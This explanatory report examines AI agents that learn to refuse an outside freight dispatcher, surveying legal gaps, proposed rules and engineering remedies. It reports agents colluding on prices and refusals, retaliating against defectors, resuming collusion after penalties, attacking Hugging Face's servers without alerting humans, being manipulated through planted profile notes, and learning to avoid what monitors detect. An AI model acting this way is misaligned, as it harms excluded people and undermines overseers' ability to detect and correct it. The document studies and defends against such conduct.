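The five carriers tell the official that their agents refuse the dispatcher because a human is too slow. Their protocol gives an agent 60 seconds to accept a return load, and she usually takes 40 minutes. Avoiding delay is a legitimate aim, but whether it justifies refusing her depends on facts the official can check.

| What to check | Supports the defence | Undermines it |
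|---|---|---|
| When agents offer return loads | Minutes before the truck leaves | Hours before the truck leaves |
| What happens during an open offer | The protocol holds the load, so nobody else can take it | Other carriers can still take the load |
| When the network set the limit | Before the refusals began, after delays had caused losses | After the refusals began, with no record of losses |
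| How the network treats slow insiders | It suspends them too | It lets their agents wait hours for a manager's approval |
| How the agents treat a fast outsider | They accept an outside AI agent that answers in seconds | They refuse that agent as well |

The defence may be only partly right. Suppose the five have 100 return loads a month to sell and offer 70 of them more than two hours before the truck leaves. Waiting 40 minutes for her reply does no harm with those 70 if other carriers can still take the load while she decides. Speed would then justify refusing her the 30 urgent loads but not the rest. The network could also let her set standing instructions, such as "accept any load to the port under €300", which software could apply immediately.

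If the network were dominant under EU law, it might have to build such an option. In the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm can refuse access to a platform it has built for others to use if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise, the firm must make access possible within a reasonable time, and may charge a suitable fee.

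The official can also test the carriers' explanation by rerunning the dispatcher's old requests on copies of their agents, with her replies arriving within five seconds. If the agents still refuse her, speed isn't the reason. If they accept her as often as they accept insiders, the carriers have a real defence for urgent loads, and she has good reason to buy software that answers faster.

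## Choose a rule for conduct that existing law misses

The freight case is hardest for existing law when each of the five agents learned by itself to stop selling return loads to the dispatcher. The agents still share truck locations and quotes, but no message mentions her, and no carrier is dominant. An official could prove that the agents treat her much worse than insiders and still have no law to apply. A legislator could write a new rule for such cases, but should first check how much existing law covers.

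### Three gaps

Exclusion that agents learn separately can escape competition law's rules on both agreements and dominance. It involves no agreement, and five carriers that each hold a fifth of the market could be dominant only collectively, which American law hardly recognises. But the FTC and the UK's CMA can sometimes act without proving an agreement, and German law bars even some non-dominant firms from unfairly obstructing smaller businesses that depend on them. The dispatcher would struggle to use the German law, because she depends on the five carriers together rather than on any one of them.

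Consumer law helps her even less, since it mostly protects people who buy for themselves. For example, New York requires merchants to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price, according to FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*. This disclosure may help an overcharged shopper, but not a rival whom the agents refuse.

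The second gap concerns people who lose out because they don't use AI, such as a job applicant whose own writing scores worse than a model's. EU employment directives cover six grounds of discrimination and the UK's Equality Act lists nine, but neither these nor the main American employment laws include a person's choice of writing tools. Someone who avoids AI out of deep moral conviction might have a claim in the UK, where a tribunal has accepted that a belief about climate change can qualify for protection.

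Laws against indirect discrimination cover part of this gap, because they can apply when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. But the effect on the group can be much smaller than the effect on the individuals who don't use AI. Suppose a model shortlists 40% of applicants who use AI and 25% of equally good applicants who don't. Applicants who don't use AI are then only 63% as likely to be shortlisted as those who do. If 80% of men and 50% of women use AI, the model shortlists 37% of men and 32.5% of women. Women's rate is 88% of men's, which would not be a warning sign under a common American rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 80%.

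AI and data protection laws help more with procedure. The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, but its checks for bias focus on fundamental rights and on discrimination that EU law already prohibits. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of significant, fully automated decisions, whatever the reason for the decision, and UK law has similar safeguards. The United States has no federal equivalent. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance?*, Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027 and puts most of its duties on the firms that use such systems.

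The third gap is harm outside any market. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, computer crime laws were relevant even though competition law was not. Harm without a break-in is harder to address under existing law. Colville mentions that people already use agents to book tennis courts. If a group's agents take every evening slot at a free public court and pass the spare ones to each other, people without agents can't play. Nobody has sold anything or excluded a competitor. The EU, the UK and the US restrict using bots to get around limits on buying event tickets, but those laws don't cover a free tennis court.

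### What each rule would require

The table gives possible wording for five kinds of rule. It adapts existing proposals to cover exclusion, because most of them concern prices or large consumer platforms.

| Rule | Possible wording | What the official or victim must prove | What the firm must prove to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design | No firm may use an agent that treats people worse for being outside a network | The agent treats matched insiders and outsiders differently because of membership | Nothing, unless the law adds a defence |
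| Ban on an exchange | Competitors' agents may not use each other's private data to set prices or choose whom to serve | The agent received such data and used it | An exception applies |
| Equal terms | A firm must offer outsiders the same terms as insiders, apart from differences in cost or risk | A comparable insider got better terms | Cost or risk explains the difference |
| Open protocol | Whoever controls a protocol must let any qualified agent use it | The outsider asked for access and didn't get it | The outsider failed a published standard |
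| Strict liability | A firm must pay for losses its agent causes by excluding an outsider, even if the firm took care | The agent excluded the outsider and caused the loss | Taking care is no defence |

### Banning a design or an exchange

Harrington proposed inspecting pricing programs and prohibiting those with certain properties, such as punishing a rival that cuts its price. A ban on treating outsiders worse would apply the same approach to exclusion. The ban would work best against a written list of approved partners, which anyone can read. It would work badly against an agent that has learned to refuse carriers who reply slowly or write informally, because that agent may reject nearly all outsiders without using network membership.

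Checking an agent's instructions would not solve this. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two simulated firms run by Google's Gemini decide how much to make of each of two products. With a prompt about efficiency, each firm took over one product within two rounds. With a prompt about beating the competitor, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. The experiment was very small, and firms may specialise for reasons other than collusion, but the result suggests that a regulator can't judge a prompt by how aggressive it sounds. Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their prompts and test agents in simulations before using them, and that regulators protect firms whose agents decide independently.

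Hartline and colleagues would shift the burden to the firm, which would have to keep passing their audit of its pricing data. That could work for some price collusion, but the audit can miss exclusion.

A ban on exchanging data is easier to enforce because investigators can trace the data. The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would prohibit pricing algorithms that use or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data. It would also presume an agreement in some cases, which would spare officials from having to prove one, the hardest part of a Section 1 case. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*.

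A similar California bill has failed. It would have allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, with an exception for credit-scoring tools, according to AGORA's *California SB 295 (California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025)*. Such an exception could matter to the dispatcher if the agents were refusing her because of a credit service's mistake.

A ban on exchanging data fails when agents learn from their own dealings, because there is no forbidden data to trace. It can also stop harmless exchanges, such as carriers sharing truck locations to avoid empty trips.

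### Equal terms and an open protocol

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* is the most detailed proposal for equal treatment. Under the June draft, a large platform would have to let a customer's chosen agent act "on the same terms as a user". A platform that rejected an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to give its reasons to the agent's provider and the FTC. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC, which could grant access if the rejection was arbitrary or the platform's information did not support it.

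This procedure would suit the dispatcher, who now cannot find out why the agents refuse her. But the draft covers only consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so it would not apply to five freight carriers. Warner introduced the bill in July, and it is now before a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm expects disputes over what counts as "functionally equivalent" access. Similar disputes would arise in freight, where the carriers could always argue that the dispatcher differs from an insider in some important way.

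Others would put the duty on the companies that supply AI models. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a duty modelled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes barring suppliers from cutting off customers, or giving them slower service, because they compete with the supplier. Either rule could help if the carriers' AI supplier refused to sell the dispatcher an agent, but not if the supplier treated her fairly and the carriers' agents then refused to deal with her.

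The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, wants broader rules. Its *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Its June recommendations, in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, included audits, interoperability and a ban on dominant companies using their infrastructure to shut out rivals. The group has also suggested that a neutral body set security standards for agents, so that platforms can't use safety as a pretext. This proposal is useful even to someone who rejects the others, because it would give both sides a test that neither controls.

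A duty to open the protocol, which the EU already imposes on the largest platforms, is narrower than a duty to offer equal terms. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) describes how the European Commission ordered Google in July 2026 to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services can use. Bologa argues that regulators must be able to uphold a company's security objection as well as reject one, and should examine the safeguards the company applies to its own assistant. FBT Gibbons likewise suggests asking whether a platform's own agent has to pass the same checks as everyone else's.

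In many networks this duty would change little, because the main protocols are already open. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, began at Anthropic and now belongs to a foundation that also manages other standards, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*. A certificate requirement or partner list that a network has added is more likely to keep an outsider out. Even with full access to the protocol, the dispatcher could only send requests, which the agents could still refuse.

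### Making principals pay

Strict liability would end arguments about what a carrier knew or intended. It would also give the carrier a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of. Warner's draft moves slightly in this direction by holding an agent's provider responsible for a pattern of violations. But as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software without requiring proof of fault. They compensate people for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so they would not cover the dispatcher's lost business.

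This kind of rule suits the Hugging Face incident better than the freight case. Breaking into a company's servers is clearly wrong, so the only question is who pays. In the freight case, a legislator would first have to define which refusals count as exclusion, because refusing a customer is usually lawful. Without a good definition, a carrier might owe damages to everyone its agent turned down.

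Causation is also hard to prove. Each carrier can truthfully say that the other four would have refused the dispatcher anyway, so its own refusal made no difference. A law could avoid this problem by dividing damages by market share. California's Supreme Court did this in 1980 for people harmed by a drug that many companies had made, because they could no longer tell which company's pills had caused the injury.

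### The case against new rules

Some critics think existing law is enough. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which is sceptical of new regulation, argues that disputes over AI products raise familiar competition questions. Its paper *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* also warns that rules written without AI in mind may soon be out of date. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* finds that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers AI models well enough for now, and the European Commission decided in April 2026 that the Act needed no revision. These are reasonable grounds for leaving the Act alone, but they don't show that the law covers the five carriers, because the Act applies only to very large platforms.

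A more general objection is that a new rule will punish innocent firms. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning useful conduct than about missing harmful conduct. He reasoned that high prices attract new competitors, while a mistaken precedent can last for decades. When few agents are harmful, a test can also flag more innocent agents than harmful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents exclude outsiders, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 harmful agents and 95 innocent ones. Banning them all makes sense only if a harmful agent does at least about 2.4 times as much damage as a mistaken ban.

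But the official can retest flagged agents before banning them. If the second test uses new requests, so that its errors are independent of the first test's, about 32 harmful agents and 10 innocent ones remain flagged. Easterbrook's reasoning is also weaker for exclusion than for high prices, because exclusion can keep out the competitors who are supposed to correct the problem. It still has some force in freight, where a new carrier may only need to lease a few trucks.

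New rules could also destroy useful cooperation. If sharing truck locations saves the five carriers €5 on each of 1,000 monthly loads, closing the channel wastes €5,000 a month. It is usually better to regulate the refusal and leave the channel open. But the same location data could also help enforce the refusal, because it would reveal an insider who secretly supplied the dispatcher.

Perhaps the best objection is that a duty of equal treatment protects inefficient rivals. Regulation did this in American trucking from 1935 to 1980, when federal regulators controlled entry and supervised rates, shielding established carriers from cheaper competitors. If the dispatcher's late confirmations cost the five carriers €4,000 a month and she pays them €3,000 in fees, a duty to serve her on the usual terms would make them lose €1,000 a month.

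The rule can avoid this by letting the carriers charge for the delay. If she will pay €4,000, the trade is worth making, and if she won't, they may refuse her. Warner's draft similarly allows fees proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access. But courts or regulators would then have to check the carriers' figures and judge prices, which they have good reason to avoid. That is a strong argument for applying the duty only where an outsider has no practical alternative.

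Any rule also needs a capable enforcer. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports two doubts about Warner's draft from the law professor Ellen Goodman: nobody yet knows how to prove that an agent stayed loyal to its user, and a 2026 Supreme Court decision has made the FTC less independent of the president. The first doubt is less serious for a rule requiring equal terms, because an official can measure how an agent treats two senders without knowing why.

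### Applying the rules to separate refusals

The table applies each rule to the five carriers.

| Rule | Would it catch separately learned refusals? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design | Only if the agents refuse her because she is outside the network | Many tests, and some false alarms |
| Ban on an exchange | Probably not, though it might catch the shared quotes | €5,000 a month if it also stops the sharing of truck locations |
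| Equal terms | Yes, unless cost or risk explains the refusals | Officials have to check the carriers' costs |
| Open protocol | No, because the agents could still turn her down | Building and securing the access |
| Strict liability | Yes, if the law counts parallel refusals as exclusion | Carriers may also have to pay for reasonable refusals |

Strict liability might cover the refusals without deterring them. The five carriers gain €9,000 a month by refusing the dispatcher. If she loses €5,000 a month and only she can claim, they can compensate her and still keep €4,000 a month. To deter them, shippers would also have to recover the extra €12,000 a month they pay, which means proving what the price would have been without the refusals.

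A limited duty of equal terms therefore fits this case best. It should apply only when firms that together control most of the supply refuse the same outsider, and she has no practical alternative. The carriers should be free to charge her for any extra cost. They also need fair warning, because a carrier whose agent decides alone may not know that the other four have refused her. The official could notify all five, give them a month to offer terms or explain their refusal, and penalize them only for what they do afterwards.

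Even this rule isn't worth using everywhere. On this route, lower prices would take about 17 months to offset the cost of a €200,000 investigation, so officials should reserve investigations for larger markets or for networks that refuse many outsiders in the same way.

The other two gaps need different rules. The law could require employers to show that a preference for machine-written applications helps them choose better workers, and to offer human review to anyone their software rejects. Employers could still test applicants' skill with AI when the job requires it. The city could limit each person's tennis court bookings and offer cancelled slots by lottery, without having to prove anything about anyone's agent.

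## Change the agents and check that outsiders fare better

Suppose the five carriers must now offer the dispatcher the same terms they offer each other. Their engineers have to change the agents, and the official has to check that the change worked. The right change depends on what caused the unequal terms. Before changing anything, the engineers should save a full copy of each agent, including its memory and messages, or the repair may destroy the evidence.

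### Reducing favouritism

The easiest fix is to change the model's instructions. Xu and colleagues told their screening models to focus on a résumé's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. They also tried a majority vote between the original model and two small models that showed little preference for their own writing. The table shows how much each model preferred its own summaries over human ones, in percentage points, after adjusting for quality.

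| Screening model | No fix | Instruction | Vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction cut the preference by 17% to 62% and the vote cut it by 60% to 71%, but neither removed it. With a preference of 30 points, GPT-4o's panel would still choose the machine-written summary about 65% of the time. The vote also lets two small models overrule a more capable one, so engineers should check that the panel still picks the better offer when offers differ in price or reliability.

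Xu and colleagues chose these fixes because they suspect that models favour writing they recognise as their own. But models often favour a certain style, whoever wrote the text. In freight, a simple program could remove the style by reducing every offer to its price, pick-up time and truck type before the shipper's agent sees it. "Can do Tues, 1150, call me" would then look the same as a polished paragraph with the same terms.

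Reasoning before answering helps reduce models' favouritism towards a group. When Soffer and colleagues had models reason step by step, the models adopted a wrong answer given by seven unlabelled participants in 6.7% of trials, down from 13.3%. The rate was 8.1% when the seven belonged to the model's own group and 5.6% when they belonged to another, neither significantly different from 6.7%. But Soffer and colleagues cite research in which reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority answer. A shipper's agent that reasons more might therefore ignore accurate warnings about a carrier.

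Labelling other agents as trustworthy is riskier. Without step-by-step reasoning, models adopted the wrong answer in 19.6% of trials when the seven were labelled "safety-aligned", and in 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. Models still favoured their own group in both cases. A "trusted carrier" badge could likewise make a false report about the dispatcher more persuasive. Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents form their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, and that someone outside the system verify identities.

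Verified identities matter because some agents treat people fairly only while they believe they are dealing with people. Wang and colleagues planted false statements in agents' profiles and notes to suggest that the other group was not human. In the point-sharing game, the agents' average choice then moved to about the third option, which gave 16 points to the insider and 8 to the human. The researchers then added two safeguards, one that kept identity information in protected fields and restored it after any change, and one that checked each new note for unverified claims about who was human. The average choice returned to the equal split.

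This was a small prototype, and it protects only people verified as human. If the dispatcher buys an AI agent to write her offers, she may lose the protection.

### Penalties for collusion

If the agents are colluding, engineers should first find out whether they punish members that stop colluding. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices by trial and error. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that kept undercutting them. When they later paired each agent with a copy of itself, both kinds could earn nearly as much as a cartel.

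The researchers then copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival could learn to match the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made undercutting unprofitable. The profits looked the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A single seller willing to undercut can bring prices down if nobody retaliates, but if agents do, engineers have to remove the retaliation or make it costly.

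*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tests a penalty in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. After each round, a program subtracts φ × X from a seller's profit, where φ is the estimated chance that a regulator would catch the overpricing and X is a running total of the damage the seller has done.

To calculate φ, the program places the average market price on a scale, z, from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. From round 25 onwards,

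φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average z over 25 rounds − 0.2) + 0.5 × any rise in z since the last round,

up to a maximum of 1. The running total is

X = 0.9 × last round's X + 0.15 × (price − competitive price) × units sold,

and a price at or below the competitive level adds nothing to it.

If both sellers keep charging the monopoly price, φ is 0.66 and each seller eventually loses about 16 of the 34 it earns per round, leaving 18, which is less than the 22 it would earn by competing. But the penalty is much lower for smaller overcharges. If both charged 1.65, each would keep about 27 after the penalty, so moderate collusion would still be more profitable than competing.

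The experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1 agents with the "profit" prompt, which had produced the higher prices. Without a remedy, their average price was 1.73. A warning in the prompt that a regulator was watching lowered it to 1.58, and the penalty lowered it to 1.51. The penalized agents saw only their reduced profits, and nothing in their notes clearly showed that they had noticed a regulator. Adding a third seller that charged random prices close to 1.47 lowered the average to 1.33, which was below the competitive price for that larger market. These figures are rough because they come from one model and only seven runs of each kind.

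*Institutional AI* (2026) also found that enforcement reduced the severity of collusion in simulated markets more than a warning did. Over 90 runs per condition, the average severity rating was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 when the prompt contained a rule against collusion, and 1.82 when the system enforced its rules.

A penalty on high prices would not stop the five carriers from refusing the dispatcher, because a refusal has no price. The engineers or the official would have to penalise the refusal itself. In the earlier example, each carrier earns €2,400 a month while all five refuse her and €600 if they all supply her, so the expected penalty has to exceed €1,800 per carrier per month. If the official catches half of the refusals, the fine has to be above €3,600. The result with the third seller suggests that ending the refusals would also put downward pressure on prices, because the dispatcher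 could compete again.

### Replacing agents and erasing memories

Penalties may work less well once agents have a history of colluding. In *Sticky Collusion*, pairs of agents checked each other's code. They were supposed to accept work only after seeing its complete log, but their channel was too short to carry one, and they usually earned more by accepting anyway. Once both agents had started ignoring the rule, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of the three models tested. A message explaining the violation reduced the share of rounds in which both GPT-6-Luna agents broke the rule from 83% to 19%, but the share stayed above 80% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The penalty may have worked better on the pricing agents partly because they faced it from early in each run, before they had settled on a price.

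Replacing one of the two agents didn't solve the problem either. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. The newcomer always followed the rule at first, then learned from the reward to break it.

When the reward also stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Erasing only their messages, their private notes or the reasons they had given for accepting or rejecting work usually failed. The most reliable fix was to remove the cause by letting the channel carry complete logs. After that change, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

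These results come from a single game about checking code, but they suggest that the carriers' engineers should first erase what all five agents remember about the dispatcher, including any shared list, and then address the reason for the refusals. If the agents refuse her because she confirms bookings too slowly, standing instructions may be enough. If the refusals are profitable because they raise prices, the agents could learn to refuse her again, so the engineers also need a penalty or a design that makes refusing her difficult.

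### Adapting human remedies

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents.

| Human tool | Version for agents | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower an agent's reward, remove its tools or channel, or ban it | It may be unclear which agent or training step caused the harm, and a banned agent can return as a slightly altered copy |
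| Leniency and whistleblowing | Spare the first agent to confess, or reward agents that report others | False reports, retaliation, and agents that don't recognise their own conduct as collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Log messages, actions and changes to memory, and audit at random | Agents can act alike without coordinating, and may learn to avoid whatever triggers an alarm |
| Market design | Hide identities, delay information, restrict messages or mix different models | Agents can signal through timing, and the restrictions also block useful cooperation |
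| Governance | Document each agent, separate its overseers from its operators, test it in stages and keep a way to shut it down | People can't review millions of decisions, and the models are hard to interpret |

Identity and attribution are smaller problems if the official penalises the carrier instead of its agent. A carrier can't easily replace itself with a copy, and the official doesn't have to find the training step that caused a refusal. The carrier's engineers still have to find it, but they have the necessary access and a reason to look.

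Hiding senders' identities may help the dispatcher most. If all requests for return loads use the same form and reveal the sender only after an agent accepts, the agents cannot easily refuse her for being an outsider. The form could still include facts that matter, such as how often the sender confirms late. Hiding identities will fail if the agents can recognise her from her usual routes, so the official should test whether they can guess which requests are hers.

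### Rewarding agents that report

None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, so engineers who want agents to report will probably have to reward them for it. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal for doing this with price cartels. The first agent to cut its price is promised compensation for any income it loses if the others punish it. If the promise breaks the cartel immediately, nobody has to pay. The carriers' provider could similarly protect the first agent that sells to the dispatcher again. But agents might take turns colluding and claiming the reward, so the reward has to stay below what they could gain from such a scheme.

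Retaliation is another obstacle. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes anonymous reports that use ring signatures, which prove that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. The reporting agent pays a deposit, and a program pays the reward automatically once someone verifies the collusion. In a network of five carriers, though, each carrier that didn't report would have only four suspects.

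Ye and Steinhardt tested how to deal with false reports. They simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery, with half of the agents disposed to break the rules. Some of these agents had learned from unrelated examples of bad advice and insecure code. When every reported agent was removed, false reports got honest agents removed nearly as fast as dishonest ones in two of the three simulations.

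The researchers then gave each agent a reputation, which determined how much its reports counted. In the simple version, an agent with v accurate and f false reports has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). An agent with three of each scores 5/9, or 0.56, so it can protect its reputation by mixing true and false reports. In a stricter version, each false report counts more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the same agent scores 5/24, or 0.21.

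Ye and Steinhardt scored each method on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing honest agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The stricter reputation scored between 1.8 and 4.5, and ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests. Removing anyone who filed a false report scored as high as 6.8, but fell as low as 0.7 because it also punished honest mistakes. The stricter reputation is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows what kind of dishonest agents to expect.

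All these methods need someone to check whether a report is true. In the freight market, the terminal's gate log can show whether an agent held slots it didn't need. A report that another agent "seems to avoid" the dispatcher is much harder to check. Reporting also won't help if all five agents benefit from refusing her and their rules don't forbid it.

### Setting the test before the repair

Before the engineers start, the official should set the largest gap that would count as a cure, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to accept whatever gap remains. If the limit is 3 points and the dispatcher sends 200 requests a month, she could still lose six hires a month, compared with 28 at the original gap of 14 points.

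Repeating the matched test with 400 pairs and finding no significant gap would not be enough. In the original test, the agents gave different answers to the two versions in 26% of pairs. If that continues, the 95% interval will extend about 5 points either side of the result, so even a measured gap of zero could hide a real gap of 5. The official should instead require the whole interval to lie below 3 points. If the repair has removed the gap completely, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is

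(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.26 / 0.03² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The official could build these pairs from less than three months of loads on this route. If the repair leaves a real gap of 2 points, passing would take about nine times as many pairs, so in practice the repair must close nearly all of the gap to pass.

The official should also test for other ways the agents could disadvantage outsiders. Suppose the engineers erase the agents' memories, close the channel and mark the dispatcher as a verified human. The table shows what the official might find.

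| Measure | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between insiders and the dispatcher | 14 points | Whole interval below 3 points | 0.5 points (−1.6 to 2.6) |
| Dispatcher's requests accepted | 48% | At least 52% | 55% |
| Gap between insiders and an outside AI agent | 13 points | Whole interval below 3 points | 9 points (7 to 11) |
| Extra time the dispatcher waits for a reply | 2 minutes | At most 10 minutes | 95 minutes |
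| Insiders' saving from sharing truck locations | €5 a load | At least €4 a load | €1 a load |

The repair meets the first two targets. The second target is needed because the carriers could close the gap by refusing each other more often, which would not help the dispatcher.

The other three results show different failures. In one, the agents still disadvantage an outside AI agent, so the repair protects only outsiders with a particular label. The engineers need to find and remove whatever the agents use to tell that agent from an insider.

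The dispatcher now gets her trucks, but she hears about them so late that she may miss the morning slots. The agents may be favouring insiders in a new way, or a new identity check may be slow. The delay hurts her either way, so the official should treat it as a failure and have the engineers fix it. The official should also track how many loads she wins, because Google's rivals regained places in its shopping box without regaining their business.

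Finally, closing the channel has cost the carriers most of the money they saved by avoiding empty trips. The engineers could replace the channel with a separate program that receives truck locations from all six carriers and matches trucks to loads. If the program sent each carrier only its own match, the carriers would keep most of the savings, but their agents could no longer easily see who had supplied the dispatcher.

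### Keeping watch afterwards

A repair can stop working when a carrier updates its model or the agents learn something new. The official should repeat the full test after major updates and run a smaller one every month. A monthly test of 100 pairs has about an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point gap if it returns, but would usually miss a gap of 3 points.

Someone other than the carriers and their provider should keep the logs, in a place where the agents can't read or change them. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents with access to records of their own behaviour may learn what the monitors look for. For the same reason, the official should vary the timing and wording of the tests and keep comparing the results with how the agents treat the dispatcher's real requests.
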